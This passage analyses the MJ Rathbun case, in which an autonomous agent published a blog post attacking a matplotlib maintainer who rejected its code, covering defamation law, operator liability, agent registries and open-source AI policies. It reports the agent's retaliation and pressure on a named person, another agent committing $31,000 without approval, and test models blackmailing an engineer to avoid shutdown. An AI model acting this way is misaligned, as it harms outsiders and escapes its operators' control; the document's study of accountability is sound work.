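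Shambaugh holds operators responsible for what their agents do, but he complains that nobody can find them because there is "zero traceability". Daniel Feenberg, the sceptical commenter on Schneier's blog, put all the responsibility on the human, because an AI can't take it on any more than a typewriter can. He is right about the software, but a typewriter prints only what somebody types, so the comparison doesn't explain what this operator did wrong if they didn't type the attack. Two readers of Shambaugh's fourth account offered comparisons that explain it better. One parodied the operator as someone who pulled a trigger without looking. The other thought it was more like leaving a gun where a monkey could find it.

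Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame* argues instead that society "may sometimes want to hold the agents themselves responsible", once they have adapted to their surroundings so much that nobody can fully predict them. The AI Incident Database's summary of the case similarly lists both an unknown deployer and MJ Rathbun itself as having deployed the system. It is hard to see what holding MJ Rathbun responsible would involve, since it had no money to pay damages. A computer science professor interviewed for *No One to Blame* compared the situation to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog.

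### Setting up, not reading, leaving it running

The operator gave the agent a GitHub account and a blog, told it to write often about its dealings with other people, and required no review. A program that constantly writes in public about strangers' decisions will sooner or later write something false or cruel about one of them, so the operator bears some blame even though they could hardly have predicted this particular attack. Shambaugh notes that this type of attack had not happened before. The operator is more to blame if they, rather than the agent, wrote "Don't stand down" into SOUL.md.

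The operator could have read the post before it went up in about five minutes, and would not have needed to know anything about matplotlib to notice that it called a named volunteer insecure and prejudiced. Approving every post would make the agent much less autonomous, which is a fair reason to let it file bug reports without review but a poor one for letting it publish posts about named people. When the agent did ask for approval, the operator told it to stop asking.

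The operator's conduct in the six days after the attack is the hardest part to excuse. By then the agent had reported the bad reception and the operator could read the post at any time, but they left it online and left the agent running. This criticism holds regardless of whether anyone ordered the attack, who wrote SOUL.md or which model produced the text. Of the uncertainties about the case, only the possibility that there was no agent at all would undermine it.

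### Opinion and checkable fact

Shambaugh repeatedly called the post defamatory, but no court has considered it. American courts mostly follow the definition in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. A person who sues has to show:

- a false statement of fact about them that would damage their reputation;
- publication, which means that the statement reached at least one other person and that no privilege, such as the one for testimony in court, protected it;
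- fault on the publisher's part, which means at least negligence;
- resulting harm, or a type of statement for which the law presumes harm.

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement phrased as opinion can still be defamatory if it implies facts that can be proved false. The agent's "Here's what I think actually happened" therefore doesn't by itself protect the passage that follows, which could still be defamatory if it states or implies such facts.

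| What the agent wrote | Checkable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib had merged at least seven speed improvements by Shambaugh, one of them 25% | Yes | No claim, since he doesn't dispute it |
| He had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Partly | Close to the project's rules, but omits the reason he gave |
| He had hidden other bots' comments | Yes | Unconfirmed, and not very damaging even if false |
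| The 36% speed-up was the agent's own work | Yes | False, but a boast about the agent and not a statement about him |
| A thought about his own value, in quotation marks | Hardly | Readers would probably take it as imagined |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | No | Opinion about a motive, based on facts that the post lists |
| "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (in the GitHub comment) | No | Opinion |

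The most hurtful sentences on this list are the safest legally, and the checkable ones are mostly true or harmless. Shambaugh's best argument would be defamation by implication, which many American states recognise. It applies when a writer arranges true facts, or leaves one out, so that readers draw a false conclusion. Someone who read only the attack post would conclude that Shambaugh accepted his own speed-ups and refused an equivalent one only out of hostility to AI, because the post left out his stated reason, that the task was set aside.

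A defendant could reasonably respond that Shambaugh's comment said the issue was for human contributors, so a court might find it substantially true that he closed the request because the contributor was an AI. The invented details he mentioned could support a stronger claim, but he never listed them. He also reported no lost job, so damages might be small unless the law presumed harm.

A defendant might also argue that nobody takes an AI's output for fact. That argument succeeded in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which a radio host sued over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up about him. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) reports the court's conclusion that a reasonable user in those circumstances could not have understood the output as stating actual facts. Tedone thinks this assumption may become harder to sustain as people rely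 on AI in their daily and professional decisions. It is already hard to apply to MJ Rathbun, whose attack post was a finished essay on a public website with links to real pull requests, whereas the user in *Walters* was questioning a chatbot in private. Shambaugh's rough impression that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent suggests that many readers took at least part of the post seriously.

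### Who published it, and with what fault

In most disputes over AI and defamation, a human repeats what a chatbot said. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the American law firm Haynes Boone, gives the example of a sportswriter who asks an AI platform about a college football player and prints its false answer. The player sues the writer, the newspaper and the platform. The writer is an obvious defendant because they chose to print the claim without checking it. As far as anyone knows, Shambaugh's case has no equivalent of the writer, because the text went from the model to the website without going through a person.

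GitHub hosted the post, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others put on it. It also protects a website's users from liability for material provided by someone else, so the operator might argue that the agent was someone else. That argument looks weak, because the statute means another person or entity, and the agent was a program running on the operator's machine.

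The operator is the most natural candidate for publisher. They ordered the blog, set its general subject and later used it for their own statement. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) reaches a similar view of Canadian law and opens with this incident. Canadian courts can hold people liable if they "aided, assisted, and advised" in a publication. The paper suggests that giving an agent its role and objectives, or failing to install safeguards, might be enough. It also cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. That case concerned careless advice to a customer, so applying it to defamation is a prediction. If the prediction is right, the operator's ignorance of the text would help them little in Canada, where a defamation claimant does not have to prove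 carelessness or intent.

In the United States, the operator's state of mind matters more, and how much depends on whether the target is a public figure or official. A private person generally has to prove negligence, while a public official or public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Negligence would probably be the standard for Shambaugh, because he was a volunteer whom few people outside his field had heard of, and a speaker can't turn somebody into a public figure by attacking them.

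Not having read the post is no excuse under a negligence standard, because a court would ask whether a reasonably careful person would have let the agent publish unread essays about strangers. Under the actual malice standard, the same fact would help the operator considerably. A person who has never seen a statement has no belief about whether it is true, and courts do not treat a mere failure to check as recklessness. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but "you respond, dont ask me" sounds more like a lack of interest. A politician attacked by an unsupervised agent could therefore have a weaker case than Shambaugh, and the less the operator looked at, the weaker the case would be.

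The law also gives the six days after the attack less weight than ordinary morality does. American courts generally treat a web page as published once, on the day it goes up, so leaving it up does not count as publishing it again. Under an older rule, people can be liable for knowingly leaving someone else's defamatory words on property they control. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court applied this rule to a tavern owner who had not removed a message about a woman from the washroom wall. An operator who insisted that the agent's words were not their own would invite a comparison with the tavern owner, although it is uncertain whether a court would extend the rule to a blog.

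### California's AB 316 and the absence of a lawsuit

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes AB 316, a California law approved in October 2025, as preventing defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim about harm from it solely by arguing that it acted autonomously. MJ Rathbun's operator used the agent, and arguably modified it if they edited SOUL.md. In a case under California law, they could not defeat a claim just by saying that the agent had acted by itself.

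AB 316 doesn't make the operator liable, however. Shambaugh would still have to prove every element of defamation, and the operator could still argue that the post was opinion or that they had taken reasonable care. The fact that nobody ordered the post or read it before it was published could still be used as evidence about fault, especially if a court required actual malice. It is also not known whether California law would apply, because the operator has not said where they live.

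No lawsuit over the post has been reported. *No One to Blame* states that nobody had invoked or considered a legal remedy, but its sources were consulted in March 2026 and could not show what Shambaugh had considered privately. In his posts, he asked for policy on operator liability and a correction from Ars Technica, but did not announce a legal claim. Many states allow one year to sue for defamation, which would put the deadline in February 2027.

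### Yao's four questions

Yao proposes dividing responsibility between the person who runs an agent and the people who built it, using rules that American courts already apply when one person works for another. The proposal starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, in which two people act together when each one's plan depends on the other's and each adjusts as the work goes on. Yao argues that people treat agents as if the software shared plans in this sense, though Yao doesn't believe it does, and that harm often begins when an agent departs from what the human had in mind.

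A court would look for that departure in the agent's log. Yao wants it to classify the particular harmful step, and not the whole incident, by asking:

1. Had a human given the agent an overall objective?
2. Do the logged steps, meaning the agent's stated subgoals and its use of tools, lead from that objective to the harm as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
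4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible, affected outsiders or had legal consequences?

The operator had given the agent the overall objective of fixing bugs, submitting the fixes, answering comments and blogging about the work. The agent's permissions allowed it to publish posts. The attack post affected an outsider and could have legal consequences, and according to the operator, nobody approved it before the agent published it.

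It is harder to judge how the agent's objective led to the attack, and the choice of legal rule depends on this. The agent may have published the post to pressure the maintainer who had blocked its fix into accepting it. It linked the post on the pull request it wanted reopened, which supports this explanation. Or it may have taken up a new aim that nobody gave it. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun planned to document future incidents and build a case for "AI contributor rights", which has little to do with fixing bugs.

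Yao treats this incident, one of four test cases, as mixed. When the operator delegated the task, the two were collaborating, with the operator setting the goal and the agent choosing the means. When the agent wrote the attack, it moved towards what Yao calls autonomous drift. Publication then raised the question of why the system let it publish without asking. The post itself seems better explained as pressure on Shambaugh, although it closed with a general appeal to open-source projects. A court would have trouble establishing more than that, because *Two Hours of War* is a model's story about its own actions, and the real log is gone if the operator deleted the virtual machine, as claimed on the agent's profile.

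### Contractor, employee or frolic

If the attack was a means to the operator's goal, Yao would apply the control test, which courts use to distinguish employees from independent contractors. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer who controls how the work is done generally has to pay for harm the employee does on the job. A customer who orders only a result, such as a repaired roof, generally doesn't have to pay for harm caused by the roofer's carelessness.

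Yao also tests this reasoning on the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the means, so Yao compares him to the roofer's customer and would assign responsibility to whoever built an agent that could make such commitments without asking.

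MJ Rathbun's operator is less like that customer. "Respond how you want" leaves the means to the agent, but the operator chose its tools and told it what to write about, and SOUL.md prescribed its tone. More importantly, courts usually ask whether the employer had the *right* to control the work, whether or not they used it, and the operator could inspect and change everything.

Another difference between a contractor and an AI agent is that the agent has nothing to pay with. A roofer can be sued and may have insurance, so the injured neighbour has someone to claim from even if the customer owes nothing. Yao's solution is to hold the developer liable, but the agent's inability to pay could just as well be a reason to keep the operator liable.

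If the attack served the agent's own aim, Yao would apply the doctrine of frolic and detour. Under this doctrine, an employer is liable if a delivery driver has an accident on the way to get coffee (a detour), but not if the driver has one while taking the van to another city to see a friend (a frolic). Yao regards autonomous drift as a "computational frolic", for which the user's liability "detaches entirely" and the developer becomes strictly liable (without proof of carelessness) for a defective design.

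The attack post resembles a detour more than a frolic. The agent published it on the blog it was told to keep, about a pull request it was told to make, and then went back to submitting code. A closer human comparison is a salesman who loses an argument with a customer and insults him in the company newsletter, for which the employer might well be liable. Srinivasan (2026) describes *respondeat superior* more narrowly, as requiring a principal who authorised the specific actions, and on that reading this operator might not be liable. But the rule would then rarely apply, since few employers authorise the careless acts they end up paying for.

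Constitutional limits on defamation law are also an obstacle to holding the developer strictly liable. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states set their own standard of liability for defaming private people, as long as they required some fault. A plaintiff who called the attack post a product defect would still be seeking damages for its statements about him, so a court might well require him to prove fault.

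It would also be odd to hold an operator less liable the further the agent strays, because that would reward operators for ignoring what their agents do. Yao's discussion of this case partly avoids the problem by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The first factor counts strongly against this operator. The second counts somewhat less, because no earlier attack by the agent has come to light.

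### A duty to confirm before publishing

Yao's main practical proposal is that an agent should describe any high-risk action and get a person's approval before taking it. Publishing factual claims about someone would count as high-risk. The proposal is part of what Yao calls the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would also require a system to show how certain its information is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

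Yao's argument also covers users who switch the confirmation off, as this operator arguably would have. Yao says that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode takes on more of the blame, but that a general permission to send replies does not cover fabricated allegations about third parties. This operator's instruction, "You respond, dont ask me", is almost exactly that kind of permission. In Yao's view, the design would still be defective unless the system gave specific warnings or asked again before publishing such allegations.

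The software would have to recognise the line, though. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code already ask before they edit files or run commands, which guards against technical damage. But MJ Rathbun published the attack with the same kind of command it used to submit code, so a check on commands would have interrupted the operator for every harmless change or not at all. A useful check would have to scan each draft for people's names or hold every blog post for approval. Yao concedes that users may get used to approving such requests without reading them, and that nobody has yet tested the standard in practice.

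Yao's approach to missing records would count against the operator. Yao holds that whoever controlled the logging should bear the risk if the logs are missing, so a court could assume that the logs contained something unfavourable to that party. In a commercial service, the company would usually control the logging. Here the operator controlled the machine and, according to the notice on the agent's profile, deleted it. Shambaugh had asked only for a shutdown, so his request doesn't explain the deletion.

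### Free software has no obvious company to sue

Moving liability to the developer makes sense for an agent that a company sells. The company designs the permissions, runs the servers, keeps the logs and earns money that can pay for damage. It can also fix a fault for all its customers at once. This reasoning applies poorly to OpenClaw, which is given away for free and, according to *No One to Blame*, has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner. Strict liability normally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

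The operator also made most of the choices that mattered, including which models to use and whether the agent should keep a blog. Srinivasan raises a related difficulty about agents assembled from several companies' parts. Product law assumes that a manufacturer chose the components in advance, but agents can select them while running. In MJ Rathbun's case, the operator put the components together. Yao often writes of the "developer or deployer", and for software that people install at home, the deployer is the operator. On that reading, the operator is responsible under Yao's framework, even though it seemed to excuse them.

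OpenClaw's developers can be criticised for shipping a system in which a warning in a text file was the main safeguard between a model's draft and the public. *No One to Blame* emphasises OpenClaw's MIT licence, which disclaims liability for the software. But the licence is an agreement with people who use the code, and Shambaugh never accepted it, so it could hardly remove any claim he had against the developers. Nobody knows which company's model wrote the post, but that company could have trained the model to refuse, and it charged for its service unless the model was free.

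OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a case in which several parties could each have prevented an agent's unwanted purchase, and each can blame the others. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests asking who was in the best position to prevent the harm. For the attack post, that was the operator. A model company sees millions of requests, and OpenClaw's developers see none of what happens on a user's machine. The operator had one agent, knew what it was for and was already following its blog.

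### Was there really nobody to blame?

*No One to Blame* argues that accountability can be impossible and not just difficult. It defines accountability as a relationship in which somebody has to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a professional community. The forum can question them, judge them and impose consequences. It argues that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, nobody can answer to a forum in this way, and no amount of effort will help while the arrangement lasts. The paper calls this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

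They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that produce it, and turned each one into a question. They then answered the questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, Shambaugh's first account and a security study, and detected 17 of the conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the AI's judgment, people claiming the system was too complex to govern, and pressure for profit. They were most struck that the operator stayed out of sight for over a week, which left the agent as the only actor observers could attribute the attack to.

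Some of the 17 findings hold up well. Nobody can reconstruct the chain of causes behind the post, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions makes the chain longer. Others are doubtful:

- The authors answer the question about legal personhood by noting that nobody had invoked a legal remedy. The absence of a lawsuit doesn't show that there was no one to sue, and the operator says they are human.
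- They write that users could not clearly tell the agent from a human. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent.
- They find that the responsible person lacked the authority to intervene, because OpenClaw has no central off switch. The operator had a local one.

The "actor" also changes from question to question between the OpenClaw project, the agent and the operator. A project with no designated owner and an agent that can't feel remorse can both count towards the 17, even if the operator could answer for what the agent did. The total of 17 out of 20 is therefore a count of obstacles and does not mean that accountability was 85% impossible. The paper cautions that OpenClaw is a single and rather extreme case.

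The operator's statement is the best evidence against the strong version of the claim. Throughout the week in which the agent seemed to be the only actor, a person could have explained, apologised, deleted the post and stopped the agent. When the operator came forward, they did some of this by describing the setup, releasing SOUL.md and apologising conditionally, and readers judged them harshly in the comments. By the paper's definition, this exchange is part of an accountability relationship. Consequences were missing because the operator stayed anonymous, and the public could not question them properly or penalise them.

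The paper places its conditions on a scale, from problems that existing measures can solve to those that no arrangement could solve, such as making software feel punishment. An operator's anonymity belongs near the solvable end, because a person who sues can name an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and ask a court to order GitHub to hand over account records. Judges usually want to see evidence for the claim before they allow a speaker to be identified. The records might not identify an operator who had taken steps to hide, but nobody is known to have tried to get them. Shambaugh also found a few clues about the operator but chose not to publish them, because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive.

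## Rules that tie an agent to a responsible person

A court might have uncovered the operator through subpoenas. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview of 9 March 2026 for an actuaries' magazine, Shambaugh told Weiss that someone would have to subpoena GitHub for the email address behind the account, then subpoena the email company, and hope that its records led to a person. In his first account, he had called it impossible to find out whose computer an agent runs on.

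He also told Weiss that he didn't think the post was libelous, although he had called it defamatory in February. He thought the untrue parts were not materially damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. An agent's post can be cruel and misleading without being unlawful, and its target may then have no way to make anyone identify the operator.

### Where a link could have existed

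MJ Rathbun depended on several services, each of which could have recorded who was running the agent. The operator did not name the model providers or rented servers, so the entries for those describe common practice.

| Service | What it required in February 2026 | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Nothing | Nothing |
| GitHub account | An email address | The address, and probably login records |
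| Blog | The same GitHub account | The same |
| Moltbook | An X account, verified or not | The X account |
| Commercial model providers | Usually an account and a way to pay | Billing details |
| Rented server | Usually the same | Billing details |

Payment records would probably have been the best lead, because a bank card usually belongs to a named person, while an email address may not. The notice Slashdot quoted from the agent's profile mentions a virtual private server, which is normally rented from a hosting company.

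These records don't connect with one another, however. A program that uses an online service usually presents a token, a software key that identifies the customer to the service. According to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, tokens don't let anyone recognise the same customer or agent at a different service. A program can send its name with each request, but an attacker can copy a name. One of MJ Rathbun's model providers could have known its customer, and GitHub could have known an email address, without either being able to match the two.

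### GitHub's terms and what GitHub did

GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in the version effective from 27 April 2026, prohibit bots from registering accounts but allow a person to set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. That person must accept the terms, give a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct the account, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions." Users are also responsible for whatever they post and for any harm that results. They don't have to give a real name unless they pay for the account or sign up on behalf of a company.

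GitHub's terms from April 2024 use the same wording for machine accounts, so the clause almost certainly applied in February 2026, and GitHub did not tighten it in the April 2026 revision. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, also lists no changes to the limit of one free machine account per person. This adds little evidence, because the site's first and last records of the clause are both dated 10 July 2026.

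The operator was therefore formally responsible for the attack post from the moment it went up. It is unclear whether the operator or the agent filled in the sign-up form. If the agent did, the account broke GitHub's rules from its first day. Either way, the machine-account clause does not require anyone to publish the owner's name or mark the account as automated. Shambaugh told Weiss he had been lucky that the agent's own website identified it.

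GitHub's terms allow it to suspend the account and remove the post, but nobody has reported that it did either. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account. The operator ended the agent's activity, with a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely".

Even if an account were marked as automated, readers would not always know who was writing. In the forum thread *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a SymPy contributor described a GitHub account whose first comment came from a bot, while later ones seemed to come from a human. The contributor argued that people should be able to see the difference. Using a machine account this way would break GitHub's terms, which reserve such accounts for automated tasks. MJ Rathbun's blog also mixed agent and human writing after the operator posted a statement there.

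### The sequel at SymPy

SymPy, the algebra library, adopted a policy on AI weeks before MJ Rathbun arrived. Manita and Amari trace it to a draft that the developer Jason Moore submitted on 14 January 2026. It required contributors to understand AI-generated code and be able to defend it. MJ Rathbun then opened pull request 29145, which their paper dates to 11 February in one place and 12 February in another. The project rejected the change after contributors recognised the account.

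The policy helped them less than matplotlib's rules had helped Shambaugh, because it assumed that a person was using the AI tool. Manita and Amari quote a remark from the mailing list: "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". They present it as the community's diagnosis, but they cite a pull request by Manita himself, so the words may be his. The remark proved fairly accurate, since the operator who came forward a few days later stayed anonymous.

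On 13 February Manita opened an issue asking SymPy to restrict autonomous agents and to add a checkbox to the pull request form confirming that a human had verified the work. He also submitted an amendment, pull request 29156. The project closed it unmerged on 9 March, and the paper gives no reason. The issue was still open on 7 May. The checkbox would have had limited value because an agent can tick it as easily as a person, but a false answer would give maintainers clear grounds for a ban.

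SymPy's position had apparently changed little by the summer. On 30 June, Ryu asked the mailing list in *AI-assisted SymPy audit* (2026) whether it wanted pull requests for bugs that he and his students had found with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then verified themselves. Moore answered that the AI policy expects people to do the communicating. This is clear guidance for a professor posting under his own name, but it doesn't settle what to do about an agent whose owner is unknown.

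SciPy's *AI Policy*, largely based on SymPy's, forbids agents from writing code and submitting pull requests autonomously. NumPy's *AI Policy* contains the same clause. Both require a human to check the code and submit it.

BeeWare is a set of tools for writing apps in Python. Under its *AI policy*, an agent may open a pull request but should not carry on a conversation with reviewers, and whoever lets it post is responsible for the content. This rule would cover MJ Rathbun's operator, but BeeWare could apply it only to someone it could identify. If the operator were anonymous, BeeWare could only close the request and ban the account.

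### Six policies compared

Manita and Amari compared the AI policies of SymPy, matplotlib, the compiler project LLVM, and the OpenInfra, Apache and Linux foundations, which support many projects. They chose organisations facing the same problem in similar circumstances, so that differences between the policies would more likely reflect choices about governance. Before analysing the policies, they settled on six subjects: disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and the workload of maintainers. They then matched each policy's wording to a category and scored it from 0 to 5 on each subject. The scores for responsibility were as follows.

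| Score | Meaning | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The policy does not address the subject | None |
| 1 | It mentions the subject but sets no working rule | None |
| 2 | It makes a recommendation without enforcement | SymPy, Apache, Linux Foundation |
| 3 | It sets a binding rule that treats agents and people using AI alike | OpenInfra |
| 4 | It sets a binding rule that covers autonomous agents | LLVM, matplotlib |
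| 5 | It also includes a way to verify or enforce the rule | None |

Of the six projects, only LLVM and matplotlib addressed agents that contribute without a human's approval. Manita and Amari report that LLVM's ban predated the incident, but matplotlib may have added its ban after MJ Rathbun's pull request. LLVM may therefore have been the only one with such a rule beforehand.

The scores are less precise than they look in the table. SymPy received a 2, but its policy seems closer to a 3 because it requires the human behind a tool to understand and defend the code. The paper acknowledges that independent coders should repeat the scoring. Manita had also proposed a change to one of the six policies. The finding about agents is more reliable because a reader can check whether a policy mentions them.

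No organisation scored 5 on responsibility, which is the most relevant result for this case. Matplotlib scored 5 on enforcement because its maintainers may ban users or report them to GitHub. However, these penalties apply to an account, and an operator who loses one can open another with a new email address. GitHub's terms limit each person to one free machine account, but an email address is weak evidence of a person's identity.

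Manita and Amari conclude that projects can't solve this individually. They suggest that platforms flag bot accounts, let users report "autonomous agent" as a separate category, and support code changes signed with a verifiable digital identity. They also observe that regulations such as the EU's AI Act assume the deployer can be identified, but open-source contributors are often anonymous.

### Shambaugh's proposals

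Shambaugh had called for similar measures in his third account, kept by the AI Incident Database. He wanted policy on AI identification, ownership traceability and operator liability, with platforms obliged to enforce the rules. He listed these in a single sentence without details, but they depend on one another. Identification would let a maintainer know that a contributor is an agent. Traceable ownership would connect the agent to a person, and liability would give that person a reason to supervise it. Platforms would have to do the checking because volunteer code reviewers lack the time and can't see account records.

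In his interview with Weiss, he said that guardrails had to exist at every level, from the AI companies to tools such as OpenClaw to the operators. He didn't have a strong answer about which of them should be responsible. He advised insurers to push for a legal framework first, because it is hard to insure a risk before the law establishes who pays. He also doubted that courts could keep up if a case takes a couple of years and one person can direct a team of agents.

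### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a more detailed scheme on 27 August. It came out of a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The person or company responsible for an agent registers it with an independent registry and proves who they are.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). Like a licence plate, it reveals no name, but the registry can connect it to the owner.
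3. The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which includes the models it uses, what it may do and who authorised it.
4. A website that deals with the agent decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm that a PPID exists, or ask for parts of the profile.
5. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it through due process of law if the agent causes harm.

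If GitHub had required a PPID for every machine account, Shambaugh could have confirmed on 10 February that MJ Rathbun had a registered owner, without learning the owner's name. After the attack, he could have asked for the name. He might still have had to go to court, and he might have been refused if the post was not libelous. But if a court had ordered disclosure, he would have learned who the owner was, rather than getting an email address that required another subpoena to trace.

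The scheme could also have helped prevent the attack, because operators who know their name is in a registry have more reason to read what their agent publishes. This operator seems to have been careless more than determined to hide, and such a rule is most likely to change the behavior of careless people.

"Pairwise" usually means that an agent shows each website a different identifier, so that the websites can't combine their records on its owner. This protects privacy but reduces safety somewhat. SymPy's contributors were wary because they recognised the account name from matplotlib. If the two projects had used separate platforms and seen only PPIDs, they could not have linked the agent's accounts themselves.

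It is also hard to define what the plate is attached to. Hadfield and colleagues point out that agents can split, merge or exist as identical copies, and that the system would have to handle agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a mixed group of AIs from different companies and asks whether 18 copies with separate tasks and memories are 18 agents or one. The identity of MJ Rathbun was also unclear, on a smaller scale, because its operator kept changing the model and its character file could change too. Shambaugh told Weiss that an agent with a different core personality would be a completely different entity. This matters less for assigning responsibility, provided that every copy and version can be traced to the same owner.

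A simpler technique, Web Bot Auth, identifies the provider behind automated web traffic. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* explains that a web crawler signs each request with a private key that only its operator holds. A website can verify the signature, which is much harder to fake than a name. This is useful when a known company runs the crawler, but MJ Rathbun's operator could have signed every request and stayed anonymous, because a signature proves that the signer holds a key without showing who they are.

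### Anonymity, evasion and enforcement

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a central registry could expose a lot about what people do through their agents, so they propose limiting the data it collects. They also expect friction for people who have to prove they are not agents. This could affect many people, because a website that can't tell an unregistered agent from a person has to either let both in or ask everyone for proof. Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, some for good reasons, and an identity check would add an obstacle for the beginners whom projects like matplotlib want to attract.

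The scheme would be easy to evade if registration stayed voluntary. An operator could give an agent an ordinary account and have it pose as a human. They could also run an open model on their own computer, so that no model company could demand an identifier. Shambaugh had raised this second problem in February. Even if MJ Rathbun had run entirely on the operator's own hardware, it would have needed a GitHub account to reach matplotlib, so a check at GitHub would have covered it, though the attack post could have gone on any website.

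This makes platforms the most practical place for enforcement, but Hadfield and colleagues leave verification optional for them. An article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) goes further. Drawing on the regulation of aircraft, ships, drones and lorries, it proposes six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. Financial responsibility would mean that an injured person could get compensation as well as learn who is responsible. The comparison with aircraft is only partly helpful, because an unregistered agent looks like any other account and is easier to hide than an unregistered plane.

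In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a framework, modelled on company law, that would give owners limited liability if they register. This would cap what they can lose, though courts could remove the protection in cases of abuse. A business that fears lawsuits might well register, but MJ Rathbun's operator would have had little reason to, having lost nothing by staying anonymous.

Borgquite, a reader of Shambaugh's fourth account, suggested that projects charge agents $100 in bitcoin for each pull request, which would make operators pay without identifying anyone. Another reader replied that a determined agent might extort the money from strangers. A more ordinary problem is that an agent posing as a human would avoid the fee.

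### What the law requires so far

No known law in force in late 2026 requires operators like MJ Rathbun's to register their agents or attach identifiers to them. In August, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents was still missing. They thought companies could start their scheme without legislation by adopting existing technical standards.

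Hadfield and colleagues describe two bills that would create companies operated by agents and owned by humans. President Javier Milei's proposal was before Argentina's Congress, and a Delaware bill introduced in July would create a similar "Artificial Intelligence Company". Such a company could give people someone to sue, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that it could also let owners shift liability onto an agent. Neither bill, as they describe them, would require a hobbyist to set up such a company. GitHub still requires a free agent account to have a valid email address and a human who accepts the terms.

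## Tests and later incidents in which agents pressured or defamed people

Some other AI agents have pressured people or spread accusations about them, both in tests and on the live internet, though none of the cases below matches MJ Rathbun's matplotlib attack in every respect. These cases are relevant to whether identity checks and registries are justified, since such measures would be a heavy response to one blog post.

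### Retaliation, coercion and blackmail

Retaliation means harming someone for what they have already done. Coercion means using harm, or the threat of it, to make someone do something. Blackmail is coercion in which the blackmailer threatens to reveal damaging information unless the victim pays or obeys.

In his first account, which the AI Incident Database keeps, Shambaugh compared his case to blackmail. He wrote that blackmail by AI agents had been a theoretical issue and was now a real threat. The comparison holds only in part, because a blackmailer threatens to release damaging material unless the victim complies. MJ Rathbun published its post before Shambaugh knew it existed, made no threat beforehand, and never offered to take the post down if he reopened the pull request. Shambaugh also raised the possibility of another agent blackmailing someone else in the full sense, asking how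 many people would send $10,000 in bitcoin to hide an affair or stop a false accusation.

Retaliation fits the case best. The agent listed the post under "Counterattack" in its work log and drew the lesson that it should "fight back". Coercion partly fits, because the agent linked the post on the closed pull request, told Shambaugh to judge the code, and planned to watch whether he backed down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, go further, writing that the agent published the post "to coerce him into reversing the decision". This is a reasonable reading of the agent's posts, but those posts are the only evidence of its purpose. Whatever the agent intended, the attack could also put pressure on other maintainers, who now know that an agent may publicly attack their character if they reject its code.

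### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The experiments Shambaugh had in mind date from 2025. Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional situations where they had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the best-known one, the model could try to prevent its own shutdown by threatening to expose an engineer's extramarital affair. In others, it could leak confidential information or let someone die. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier Claude models used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 having the highest rate.

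The 96% blackmail rate comes from a scenario built to tempt the model, so it does not measure how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. According to Shambaugh, Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. MJ Rathbun's situation was much less extreme. Nobody was about to shut the agent down, and it could have asked for an explanation or moved on to another bug.

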